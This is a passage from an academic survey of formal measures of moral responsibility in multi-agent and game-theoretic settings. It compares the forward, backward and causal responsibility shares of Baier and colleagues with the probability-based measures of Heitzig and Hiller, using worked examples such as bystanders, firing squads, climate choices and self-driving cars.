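The strategic notion resembles the backward responsibility of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, but Baier and colleagues make two objections to that earlier definition. First, it requires the alternative strategy to work only from the point the players actually reached, not from every point in the information set. A player can therefore be responsible on one path but not on another, despite acting the same way with the same knowledge. Second, the definition can treat two players differently when they choose simultaneously. If each chooses without seeing the other's choice and the choices don't match, only the player placed second in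 the tree is responsible under the definition, although the order there has no meaning.

### How forward and backward responsibility are connected

The main theorem of Baier and colleagues applies to games with *perfect recall*, in which players never forget what they have seen or done. In such a game, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when, for every path that ends in the harm, it contains a coalition that is strategically backward responsible for that path, and no smaller group within it meets this condition.

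This holds in the coin game. Player 3 is responsible alone for a mismatch in open mode, and together with either of the others for a mismatch in blind mode. The smallest groups that contain a responsible coalition in both cases are players 1 and 3, and players 2 and 3, which are the two forward responsible coalitions.

The proof is short in one direction. If a group can guarantee prevention from the start, then the start is a point on every harmful path from which it could have done so. For the other direction, Baier and colleagues find the first information set on each harmful path at which the group could still have guaranteed prevention. Perfect recall ensures that no path passes through two different such sets, so the strategies for the separate sets never conflict and the group can combine them into one. Since every harmful path passes through one of these sets, the combined strategy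 prevents the harm.

The theorem connects responsibility for a type of harm with responsibility for a particular instance of it. If a group is forward responsible, then however the harm comes about, some members of the group had a chance to rule it out.

For the theorem to hold, the members of a coalition must pool what they know. Suppose again that one of two sealed envelopes contains U. A secretary knows which one, and can either approve both motions or pass the envelopes to a clerk, who must destroy one without knowing what is in it. If U got through, the pair could have prevented this by passing the envelopes on and destroying the one that contained U. Without pooling, the pair would therefore be responsible on every harmful path, yet have no strategy at the start that guarantees prevention, because the clerk doesn't know which envelope to destroy. Baier and colleagues therefore treat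 a coalition as a single player who remembers everything that any member has seen. The clerk then knows what the secretary knows, and the pair can guarantee prevention.

This assumption is reasonable for two officials who share an office, but less so for strangers who could not talk to each other. Gladyshev and colleagues are stricter and require every member of the group to know that the joint action would work, because they think knowledge that is merely spread across a group is too weak a basis for blame. By that standard, the secretary and the clerk are not responsible as a pair.

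### The Shapley value

To turn the coalitions into individual shares, imagine that the *n* people join a group one at a time. Let *g*(*C*) be 1 if the group *C* contains a responsible coalition and 0 if it does not. The Shapley value of person *i* is

(1 / *n*!) × sum over all orders of [*g*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *g*(those before *i*)].

The bracket is 1 when *i*'s arrival completes a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise, so the value is the fraction of orders in which *i* is the one who completes it. Three players can join in six orders. For forward responsibility in the coin game, they give:

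| Order of joining | Who completes a responsible coalition |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | player 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | player 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | player 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | player 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | player 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | player 2 |

Player 3 has a share of 4/6, or 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each. The same method gives strategic and causal shares. After a mismatch in open mode, player 3 has a strategic share of 1. In the blind-mode case where each player could have prevented the mismatch alone, whoever joins first completes a responsible coalition, so each has a causal share of 1/3.

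A simpler rule, in the spirit of Chockler and Halpern, would give each person a degree of 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible coalition they belong to. All three players would then have a forward degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both coalitions and the others to one each. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) divide responsibility for a software failure among the states of a program. They object to the simpler rule for the same reason, since it gives a state that is crucial to a single small coalition more responsibility than a state that is crucial to hundreds of slightly larger ones.

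This is a good reason to count all the coalitions, but there is more than one way to count them. The normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index also counts them all, and it would give the three players 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Baier, Funke and Majumdar say they chose the Shapley value because it is familiar and canonical. Braham and van Hees rejected it for single events.

### Four bystanders

Three people are injured in a car accident and need immediate first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can save one victim or do nothing. The harm occurs if at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can guarantee that everyone survives, so each of the four has a forward share of 1/4.

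Suppose bystanders 1 and 3 help, bystanders 2 and 4 do not, and one victim dies. Under the definition of Baier and colleagues, the strategic shares of bystanders 1 to 4 are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Bystander 4 alone is a responsible coalition. Bystanders 2 and 3 are another, because bystander 1 had already helped when bystander 2 arrived, so these two could have guaranteed that everyone survived by both helping. By the theorem, too, bystanders 1, 2 and 3 must contain a responsible coalition on every path to a death, because they are forward responsible. Baier and colleagues instead give bystander 4 a share of 1, because bystander 4 knew that one more helper would save the last victim, while bystander 2 could not be certain of this.

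Oddly, the corrected shares give bystander 3, who helped, as much as bystander 2, who did nothing. In the joint strategy that would have saved everyone, bystander 3 does what they actually did. A strategic share therefore does not show that a person should have acted differently. The causal notion avoids this because a minimal coalition never includes someone whose strategy would stay the same. If bystanders 2 and 4 would not have helped in any case, each has a causal share of 1/2 and the two helpers have 0.

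Now suppose that only bystander 1 helps and two victims die. If the other three would not have helped whatever the others did, any two of them could have prevented the harm by helping, so each has a causal share of 1/3. Suppose instead that bystander 4 would have helped if bystander 3 had. Bystander 3 could then have prevented the harm alone, because bystander 4 would have followed, while bystanders 2 and 4 could have prevented it only together. This raises bystander 3's share to 2/3, which Baier and colleagues explain as responsibility for failing to set an example.

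| What happened | Notion | Bystander 1 | Bystander 2 | Bystander 3 | Bystander 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has acted yet | forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 3 help | strategic | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Only 1 helps; the others never would | causal | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only 1 helps; 4 would have followed 3 | causal | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The last two rows describe the same visible events and differ only in what bystander 4 would have done in a situation that never arose. Baier and colleagues concede that fixing everyone's strategy may seem far-fetched, but reply that many stories make it clear what people would have done. A storyteller can tell us this, but an investigator at the scene would have to rely on bystander 4's word or on how people usually behave.

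### Where this account departs from Halpern and Pearl

Baier and colleagues prove that if one translates a causal model into a decision tree, the causally responsible coalitions are exactly the minimal sets that pass the but-for test. Their test doesn't allow the step in Halpern and Pearl's definition of holding other facts fixed while asking what would have happened without the act.

The example of the bodyguard and the poisoner shows the difference this makes. A bodyguard puts an antidote into a client's coffee, an assassin then adds poison, the antidote neutralises it, and the client survives. If the assassin would have added the poison in any case, the client would have died without the antidote, so the bodyguard is causally responsible for the survival. But suppose the assassin is an old friend who wants to make the bodyguard look important, and adds poison only after seeing the antidote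 go in. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the client would have survived anyway.

In this second version, neither friend alone is causally responsible. Under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, however, the antidote is still a cause of the survival, because one may hold the poisoning fixed while removing the antidote. Baier and colleagues find this wrong, since the client was never in danger. But their own way of dividing responsibility also gives a somewhat awkward result. The two friends together could have killed the client by giving poison and no antidote, so they form a responsible coalition and each has a share of 1/2 in the survival.

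The same approach changes the verdict on Suzy and Billy, making them equally responsible. Baier and colleagues object to holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, because that was not anybody's decision. They compare only what people could have chosen, and Suzy and Billy chose alike. They support this with the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim without knowing of each other. We would hold both morally and legally responsible, even if the laws of physics determined whose bullet arrived first. This argument is convincing about blame, but it does not establish whose rock broke the bottle, which may matter to someone deciding who should pay for it.

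Because the account includes people's reactions to one another, it can also represent incitement. In the earlier example, Ann loads Ben's gun, Ben doesn't fire it, and Carl shoots the prisoner. If Carl would have shot in any case, his causal share is 1. If he shot only because Ann had loaded the gun, he and Ann each have a share of 1/2.

### What the shares can be used for

The shares add up to 1 unless the harm could not have occurred or even the whole group could not have prevented it, in which case everyone's share is 0. Because the total is fixed, each share shrinks as more people become involved. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has a share of 1. If a second lifeguard who could also have saved the swimmer alone watches too, each has a share of 1/2. With ten such lifeguards, each has 1/10. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs object to this dilution in measures of causal contribution.

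The shares also don't reflect a difference that many people would consider important. Suppose ten assassins shoot a victim, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. Only all ten together could have prevented the death, so each has a causal share of 1/10. Each of the ten lifeguards has the same share, although any one of them could have prevented the death alone. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/10 for each assassin and 1 for each lifeguard.

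Baier and colleagues state that a share measures a person's responsibility relative to the other people in the same game, and that one should not compare shares across kinds of responsibility, paths or models. In the bystander table, one may therefore compare numbers within a row but not across rows. This answers the objection by narrowing what the measure is for. One could use the shares to divide a bill among the lifeguards, but not to judge whether a lifeguard who had nine colleagues is less to blame than one who was alone. Other measures also raise the more general question of whether shares of responsibility should have a fixed total at all.

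Calculating the shares can be slow. Testing whether one given coalition is responsible takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the tree. But the number of coalitions doubles with every additional person, and 20 people already form more than a million. Baier and colleagues place the calculation of a share in #P, a class of counting problems for which no generally fast method is known. (When everyone has an equal vote, symmetry gives the answer without any counting.)

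For software failures, Baier, Klatt and colleagues found that the difficulty of calculating shares of responsibility depends on what one assumes about the states that the failed run never visited. If one assumes optimistically that these states would have helped to avoid the failure, only states on the actual run can bear responsibility, and the shares are quick to calculate for simple failures such as entering a forbidden state. If one assumes pessimistically that they would have made the failure harder to avoid, the calculation is as hard as any problem in #P. In large models with few responsible states, a new algorithm identifies those states up to several orders of magnitude faster. The researchers used it to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

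### Harms that nobody can rule out

Forward and strategic responsibility both require that a coalition could have guaranteed prevention. If some risk remains whatever anyone does, no coalition qualifies and all the shares are 0. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* removes this limitation by dividing up probabilities.

In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. They crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. In fact neither brakes, and they crash. For each group of cars, one asks how low the other cars could have made the probability of a crash while the group's members still didn't brake:

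| Cars that still don't brake | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| car 1 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The 0.12 is the probability that both cars fail to stop if both brake. If car 1 joins first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, and if it joins second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.24. Car 1 has the larger value because its brakes were more likely to work, so it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash. If car 2's brakes are bad because its owner neglected them, the model should begin with the maintenance, so that the owner does not benefit from the neglect.

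The two values add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Nobody is responsible for the other 0.12. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both would have a value of 0. Unlike a fixed total of 1, this total therefore reflects how avoidable the harm was, but the cars still have to share it.

The paper also states as a general property that an agent is at least as responsible for an avoidable outcome as for any narrower outcome it includes, but this does not always hold. Suppose a careful driver on an icy road crashes with probability 0.5, but never fatally, while a speeding driver crashes with probability 0.6, and always fatally. The paper's formula gives the speeding driver a responsibility of 0.1 for a crash and 0.6 for a fatal crash. The formula seems right here and the property wrong, since speeding raised the probability of a crash only slightly but raised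 the probability of a fatal crash from 0 to 0.6.

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) measures the active, passive and contributive responsibility defined by Parker and colleagues, without dividing a total. It measures each kind in three ways. The *proportional* measure counts possible histories. For active responsibility, it is the number of histories in which the outcome occurs while the agent keeps to its plan, divided by the sum of that number and the number of histories in which the group avoids the outcome. The *probabilistic* measure weights each history by its probability. The *entropy* measure uses the rate at which the number of suitable histories grows with their length.

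The framework uses entropy because probabilities can stop being informative over long periods. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability 1/2 at each step, and compare requiring it to succeed at every step with requiring it to succeed at least once in every hundred steps. Over an unlimited time, the probability of meeting either requirement falls to 0, although the first is much harder to meet. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the first and 0.995 for the second. *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a longer account of the framework, says this measure captures how difficult an outcome is to achieve.

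In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two agents cooperate with probability 0.75 in each round, the measures gave clearly different results. Mu and Oren take this as evidence that all the measures are needed, but it also leaves users without a single answer. A particular weakness of counting histories is that the count depends on how finely the model divides up what happens. Mu and Oren leave the connection with Shapley values to future work.

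All these backward measures apply only after the harm has occurred. Gladyshev and colleagues drop that assumption, noting that people can be to blame for leaving a gun within a child's reach even if the child never touches it. In one example, a patient will die with probability 60% if untreated. An adviser can choose treatment A, B or C, which lower the probability to 55%, 30% and 10% respectively. No choice guarantees survival, so on the usual definition the adviser is never responsible for a death. Gladyshev and colleagues propose that a group is responsible if it did not keep the risk as low as it knew it could. An adviser who chooses A or B is then responsible, whether or not the patient dies.

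This standard is too demanding in other cases. A self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and none if it pulls into a car park. If the car must take the lowest available risk, it is responsible for driving on. A second definition therefore counts only increases in the existing risk, so the car is responsible for speeding up but not for driving on. But the adviser who chooses treatment A is then not responsible either, since even A is better than no treatment. Another option is a fixed limit on acceptable risk, though laws against endangering people seldom state one. Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that different situations need different definitions, and they offer a logic that can express any of these. Each definition still classifies an agent only as responsible or not. An adviser who chooses A and one who chooses B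 are both responsible for not minimising the risk, although A is 45 percentage points more dangerous than the best treatment and B only 20.

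## Measures based on the probability of harm

Heitzig and Hiller's measure captures the difference between those two advisers by comparing the probability of harm after a choice with the lowest probability the person could have achieved. An adviser who picks treatment A has a degree of responsibility of 0.45 for the patient's possible death, one who picks B has 0.2, and one who picks C, the best treatment, has 0.

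This is easy because the adviser knows all the probabilities. Often some probabilities are unknown because they depend on what other people will do or on facts nobody has established. Heitzig and Hiller propose five measures that handle unknown probabilities differently, and conclude that none clearly outperforms the others.

Heitzig and Hiller released the paper as a preprint in July 2020 and have not revised it. Two later papers develop parts of it. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) tests the measures on a few example cases. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) restates three of them and studies their general properties. In its account of the project, *A Mathematical Theory of Responsibility in Complex Multi-Agent Decision Problems with Uncertainties*, the Berlin research centre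 MATH+ lists *Quantifying Responsibility* as a preprint and *An Axiomatic Approach* as published in the proceedings of a 2022 conference on multi-agent systems.

### Why they measure probabilities

Heitzig and Hiller take their criterion from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, for whom a choice has the relevant connection to an outcome if it raises the objective chance of that outcome. Changes in probability come in degrees, whereas the NESS test yields only yes or no, so a measure based on it has to get degrees some other way, such as by counting sets. The NESS test also needs a set of acts that was sufficient for the harm, which may not exist when chance plays a part. For example, if a patient dies after treatment A, nothing anyone did was sufficient for the death.

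Raising the probability of a harm is not the same as causing it. The harm may not occur, or something else may cause it first. An action can also cause a harm that it made less likely, as when a drug that lowers a patient's risk of death kills the patient through a rare side effect. Hiller and colleagues therefore treat causing a harm and raising its chance as two separate grounds for responsibility, and measure only the second. They point out that this second ground already exists in law, since people can be guilty of attempts that caused nothing.

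They care most about climate change, where people often equate a country's responsibility with its share of past emissions. An example from the 2019 slides by Heitzig and Hiller shows what such shares leave out. Country A chooses to emit 6 or 3 units of greenhouse gas, and then country B chooses to emit 4 or 2. The climate is certain to pass a tipping point if the total is 10, does so with probability 1/2 if it is 8, and doesn't if it is 7 or less. Suppose both countries choose the higher amount, so A emits 60% of the total and B emits 40%. But A could have ruled out the tipping by emitting less, while B, choosing second, could only have lowered the probability from 1 to 1/2. Most of the measures below give A a degree of 1 and B a degree of 1/2.

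The time between an act and its effect does not change the degree of responsibility, unlike in economic models that give less weight to future damage. Someone who plants a bomb with a 50-year timer is as responsible for the explosion as someone who uses a shorter timer.

Subtracting probabilities is less obviously right. Suppose a doctor chooses a cheap treatment over an expensive one that is two percentage points safer. The slides raise the question of whether the degree should be the same when the risks are 3% and 1%, 51% and 49%, or 99% and 97%. Subtraction gives 0.02 each time. Another scale mentioned in the slides is the logarithm of the odds. On this scale the differences are 1.12, 0.08 and 1.12, so two percentage points count for much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. But eliminating a risk entirely would then be an infinite improvement, and the later papers subtract probabilities.

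### Why other people's choices get no probabilities

As the firing squad example showed, a soldier who is allowed to estimate how likely the others are to fire can claim almost no responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller call this "dodging". They design their measures to block excuses such as "it might not have mattered", and admit that the measures therefore assign responsibility liberally. They think earlier accounts were too cautious in assigning it and expect the right measure to lie between those accounts and their own.

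Another reason Hiller and colleagues give for leaving out such probabilities is that they are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess objectively. Other people's choices therefore enter the decision tree in the same way as the lost tie-break rule, as possibilities without probabilities. Each measure gives the same result whether an uncertainty comes from a person or from nature. In the squad, the results then don't depend on how many other soldiers there are, when each of them fires, or whose bullet kills.

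Chance events with known probabilities reduce responsibility. If a random mechanism loads a rifle with probability 0.1, a soldier who pulls the trigger has a degree of responsibility of 0.1.

Heitzig and Hiller also let a group count as a single agent that makes its members' choices. They note that this is incompatible with dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among the members, which is what the Shapley value does. If one person loads a gun and another fires it, each can have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and so can the two together.

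### The five measures

Each measure applies to one choice by an agent, who may be a person or a group, and compares the situation before the choice with the situation directly after it. Let *P*(*s*, *z*) be the probability of harm if the agent follows strategy *s* from now on and *z* is the true scenario.

- *Strict causation* (variant 0) gives a choice the value 1 if the harm was not certain before and is certain directly afterwards. Otherwise the value is 0.
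- The *best-case measure* (variant 1) is the increase in the probability of harm that would remain if the agent and everybody else acted as well as possible. Heitzig and Hiller call this probability the "guaranteed likelihood".
- The *worst-case measure* (variant 2) is the increase in the lowest probability that the agent can be sure of not exceeding.
- The *risk measure* (variant 3) considers the scenarios one at a time. For each, it asks how much the choice worsened the best result the agent could still achieve, and it takes the largest of these shortfalls.
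- The *negligence measure* (variant 4) subtracts from this risk the smallest risk that any available choice carried.

| Measure | Value of a choice |
|---|---|
| Best case | min over *s* and *z* of *P* after − min over *s* and *z* of *P* before |
| Worst case | min over *s* of (max over *z* of *P*) after − the same before |
| Risk | max over *z* of (min over *s* of *P* after − min over *s* of *P* before) |
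| Negligence | risk of the choice − smallest risk of any available choice |

An agent's backward degree is the sum of the values of all the choices the agent made on the way to the outcome. The best-case measure starts from the agent's actual position in the tree. The worst-case, risk and negligence measures also include every point the agent could not distinguish from that position.

The forward degree under the best-case, worst-case and negligence measures is the largest value that any available choice would have. The risk measure has a different forward counterpart, called *influence*:

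max over *z* of (max over *s* of *P* − min over *s* of *P*).

The forward-looking degree of responsibility is the largest difference, within any single scenario, between the probability of harm if the agent does the worst it could and the probability if it does the best it could. The measure based on strict causation has no forward-looking version.

An example from Hiller and colleagues shows how the four graded measures differ. A self-driving car approaches a deer. Suppose that swerving avoids a crash with probability 0.4. If the car drives straight, it will crash unless the deer moves, and the probability that the deer moves is unknown.

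| Measure | Swerving | Driving straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.6 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.4 |
| Risk | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Negligence | 0.2 | 0 |

In the best case the deer moves and driving on is harmless, so swerving adds a 0.6 probability of a crash. In the worst case the deer stays, and driving on raises the probability from 0.6 to 1. The risk measure is positive for both options, because each is the wrong choice in one of the two cases. The negligence measure subtracts 0.4 from the risk measure, since every option carries at least that much risk.

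The car's forward degrees are the largest numbers in each row: 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. (For the risk measure this is a coincidence, since influence has its own formula.)

### The gun and the window

Heitzig and Hiller test the measures on two cases in which an act might make no difference. In one, someone fires at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. In the other, someone throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already broken it. They argue that the shooter and the thrower should have a degree of 1 whatever the facts are, because each had to consider the possibility that the act would make a difference.

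| What happened | Strict causation | Best case | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired a loaded gun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fired an empty gun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threw at a window already broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threw, and another person threw later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best-case measure assigns no responsibility to someone who fires an empty gun, since the prisoner was never in danger. The worst-case measure assigns responsibility to the shooter but gives the stone-thrower 0, because in the worst case someone else breaks the window anyway. That score is hard to accept when nobody else threw and the thrower's stone alone broke the glass.

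Heitzig and Hiller say that the best-case measure assigns the stone-thrower full responsibility. Their formula gives this result only if the thrower comes first in the tree. If the other person comes first and throws, the window is already certain to break before the second throw, so the second thrower adds nothing to the probability of harm. Yet the order in the tree is arbitrary when neither person can see what the other does.

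The risk and negligence measures are 1 in every row, because there is a scenario in which the gun is loaded and one in which nobody else throws a stone at the window. The forward degrees are also 1 in both cases. Under the worst-case measure, by contrast, the thrower's forward degree is 0, so someone holding a stone in front of an intact window has no forward-looking responsibility for it. MATH+ reports that Hiller and her colleagues concluded that actions must be compared in every possible scenario, not just the best or the worst.

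In their slides, Heitzig and Hiller discuss a crime for which some measures give values between 0 and 1. A robber stabs a victim. A doctor can then treat the victim properly, which leaves a 1% risk of death, or negligently, which leaves a 50% risk. The doctor treats the victim properly and the victim survives. The robber's degree of responsibility is 0.5 under the worst-case, risk and negligence measures, because the doctor might have been negligent. It is 0.01 under the best-case measure, which assumes proper treatment. Strict causation gives 0, and would even if the victim had died, because death was never certain.

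### Warming or cooling the Earth

In a simplified version of the situation around the 1970s, humanity knows that its emissions warm the planet, but not whether the danger is too much warming or an approaching ice age. High emissions lead to disaster in the first case and prevent it in the second, while low emissions do the reverse. No probabilities are available.

Now add an earlier decision. Humanity can first find out which danger is real, or it can decline to find out and guess.

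| Course of action | Strict causation | Best case | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not learn, guessed right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Could not learn, guessed wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Declined to learn, guessed right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Declined to learn, guessed wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned, chose right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, chose wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

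Without the option to learn, humanity is fully responsible under the risk measure whatever it does, even if it guesses right. Heitzig and Hiller call this result "tragic". The worst-case measure gives 0 in both cases because disaster was possible under either policy.

Heitzig and Hiller argue that the tree must include the chance to learn, if there was one, in response to the objection that a measure which excuses the ignorant rewards people for staying ignorant. Learning would have let humanity avoid disaster for certain, so declining to learn raises the lowest achievable worst case from 0 to 1. The worst-case measure therefore assigns a responsibility of 1 to anyone who declines, whatever they guess afterwards. With the chance to learn included, humanity can escape responsibility under the risk measure by learning and then acting on what it learned.

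This answer does not work for the negligence measure, which is a serious defect in a measure meant to block excuses. Heitzig and Hiller do not discuss the problem. By their definition, declining to learn carries no risk, because a right choice is still available afterwards in each scenario, even though humanity won't know which choice that is. Either guess then carries a risk of 1, and because the measure subtracts unavoidable risk, someone who refuses to find out and then guesses wrong ends up with 0. The forward degree is also 0 before the decision to learn and 1 once humanity knows the facts, so a government that wanted to keep its responsibility low would have a reason not to pay for climate research.

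The same table applies when the unknown is another person's choice. Two friends want to meet at one of two places, and one doesn't know where the other will go. If the friend who doesn't know could have phoned but didn't, the worst-case measure gives 1, even if they happen to meet.

### Conditions that no measure fully meets

Heitzig and Hiller list conditions that a good measure might satisfy, which they call axioms. The most important for comparing the measures are these:

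- *No voids*: if a harm occurred that was not inevitable, at least one person or group has a degree above 0.
- *No unavoidable responsibility*: everyone has some strategy that is sure to leave them with a backward degree of 0.
- *Responsibility despite luck*: the shooter with the empty gun and the thrower at the broken window both have a degree of 1.
- *Larger groups bear no less*: adding members to a group never lowers its degree.
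- *Forward bounded by backward*: a group's forward degree is never higher than the backward degree it could end up with.

| Condition | Strict causation | Best case | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voids | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| No unavoidable responsibility | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Luck: empty gun | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Luck: broken window | depends on order | depends on order | no | yes | yes |
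| Larger groups bear no less | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Each measure fails on at least one example. The empty gun example counts against strict causation and the best-case measure, and the window example counts against the worst-case measure. When humanity has to guess about the climate, the risk measure makes responsibility unavoidable. The negligence measure leaves a responsibility void in that example, because if humanity guesses wrong and disaster follows, nobody has a degree of responsibility above 0.

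That void does not violate the axiom as Heitzig and Hiller state it, because their wording covers only trees without ambiguity or chance, and the climate case begins with an ambiguity. In a variant of the case, two friends who fail to meet take the place of humanity and nature. Each friend alone has a negligence of 0, but the two together, treated as making one joint decision, have a degree of 1. Heitzig and Hiller consider this kind of gap harmless as long as some group is responsible.

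The robber and the doctor show how a group can have a lower degree of responsibility than one of its members. Under the worst-case, risk and negligence measures, the robber alone has a degree of 0.5. The robber and the doctor together have a degree of only 0.01, because as a pair they could count on the proper treatment that the doctor in fact gave. Heitzig and Hiller think it would be hard to avoid this without giving up responsibility despite luck. If the robber is held responsible for what the doctor might have done, adding the doctor to the group removes the uncertainty that made the robber's act so risky.

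Heitzig and Hiller list the risk measure as failing the bound on forward responsibility, but they give no example, and it is hard to see how there could be one. If a group acts as badly as it can in the scenario where it has the most influence, the risks it takes on at least one path must add up to at least that influence.

The risk and negligence measures also depend on how the modeller divides up a decision. For example, someone who sees a stranger having a heart attack can help at once, which will save the stranger, or hesitate. After hesitating, they can still try to help, though it may be too late, or walk away. A person who hesitates and then walks away has a degree of 2, because each choice counts 1. If the tree instead contains a single decision to walk away, the degree is 1. One may think that this person did fail twice, but then the modeller has to know how many times the person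 made up their mind.

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Hiller and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy three simple requirements for the value of a choice:

1. The same act, done with the same knowledge, always has the same value.
2. An act has the value 0 if it was certain to prevent the harm and every alternative was certain to lead to it.
3. An act has the value 1 if it was certain to lead to the harm and every alternative was certain to prevent it.

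The proof uses two cars that meet on a road and must both move to their right or both to their left, but the climate case also works. If the danger is warming, low emissions prevent the disaster and must have the value 0. If the danger is an ice age, low emissions cause the disaster and must have the value 1. But humanity knows the same things in both cases, so the two values would have to be equal.

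The best-case measure does not meet the first requirement, the risk measure the second, and the negligence measure the third. Hiller and colleagues would keep the first requirement, since they think responsibility should not depend on facts outside an agent's knowledge. They suggest applying the other two only when the agent knows which act prevents the harm. This seems right, but it leaves open how to measure the responsibility of people who have to guess.

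### Relying on other people

People often rely on others to behave as expected. A driver who crosses a junction at a green light, for example, trusts the cross traffic to stop at red. The risk measure gives this driver a degree of 1 because there is a scenario in which somebody runs the red light and waiting would have avoided the crash. The negligence measure also gives 1 as long as waiting is safe, so it wrongly counts crossing at a green light as fully negligent.

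Heitzig and Hiller could reply that the modeller decides what goes into the tree. They allow a tree that contains only what the agent could reasonably believe, so a modeller might leave out drivers who run red lights. But then we must again ask which beliefs about other people are reasonable, and explain why those of the soldiers in the firing squad are not.

They give two reasons for refusing probabilities. One is that nobody can assess them objectively, which is a weak objection for traffic, where there are good statistics. The stronger reason is that people would use them as excuses. This applies to the soldiers, since each would be citing the others' wrongdoing to excuse the same wrong. If they all reason this way, the prisoner dies and nobody has much responsibility. But drivers who all trust each other to stop at red do not make a crash more likely. So a measure could perhaps admit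 forecasts that everyone can rely on without bringing about the harm.

The robber is a harder test for this proposal. If doctors are negligent in at most 1% of cases, the stabbing raised the probability of death by at most about 0.015, whereas Heitzig and Hiller's preferred approach gives 0.5. They argue that the robber was not entitled to count on good medical treatment. But 0.015 may be a fair figure for the risk of *death*, because much of what makes the robber's act so bad is the stabbing itself, a separate harm for which the robber is fully responsible.

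### Remote possibilities

The risk measure is the worst shortfall in any scenario, so a far-fetched scenario counts as much as an obvious one. Suppose the driver at the green light also allows for a lorry close behind that could not stop in time. Waiting then also has a risk of 1, so both options have a negligence of 0. If one keeps adding remote possibilities to a tree, many choices will end up like this, and neither measure will distinguish careful people from reckless ones.

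Heitzig and Hiller's framework contains a partial answer. Calling a possibility remote is a claim about its probability, and if one can justify an upper limit on that probability, the tree can include it. An ambiguity may lie between several known probabilities instead of between certainty and impossibility. If nobody knows how likely a gun is to be loaded, but the probability is certainly no higher than 1 in 1,000, firing it has a risk of 0.001, not 1. Someone who wants a lower degree has to justify the limit, which seems reasonable.

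Even so, taking the widest gap can exaggerate influence. In an example from the slides, which borrows the language of climate reports, low emissions keep warming below 2 degrees with a probability between 66% and 100%, and high emissions do so with a probability between 0% and 33%. Humanity's influence is the largest possible difference, 100 percentage points. Heitzig and Hiller point out that this calculation assumes the two uncertainties are independent. If both depend on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, then 66% may go with 0% and 100% with 33%, and the influence falls to 67 points. The result therefore depends on how well the modeller understands the uncertainties.

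The framework has no such limit for other people's choices because it assigns them no probabilities. Statistics on brake failure can lower the degree of responsibility of the driver at the junction, but statistics on drivers who run red lights cannot.

### Responsibility when no harm resulted

The shooter with the empty gun has a backward degree of 1 even though nobody died. Many people judge a killer more harshly than someone who fired an empty gun with the same intention and knowledge. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the term *moral luck* for cases like this, where we judge people partly by things they did not control. Heitzig and Hiller want to keep such luck out of their measures, and cite Nagel in support. But in the passage they quote, Nagel also warns that if we consistently ignored whatever people do not control, we would have to give up most of our ordinary moral judgements.

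They soften the verdict by distinguishing two types of backward responsibility. The person who fires a loaded gun is *factually* responsible for a death, and the person who fires an empty one is *counterfactually* responsible for a possible death. In the slides, what actually happened determines the type of responsibility but not its degree. This is close to Parfit's later view that a failed attempt can be as blameworthy as a successful one.

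The risk and negligence measures give the same number with or without a victim, so they cannot measure what anyone contributed to a victim's death. Hiller and colleagues in effect accept this when they argue that raising a chance and causing a harm are separate grounds for responsibility. The measures reflect how badly someone chose, given what they knew, and are plausible as measures of blame. They would be poor guides to compensation, since the person who fired the empty gun owes the prisoner's family nothing for a death. Compensation still requires a measure of causal contribution, such as Braham and van Hees's.

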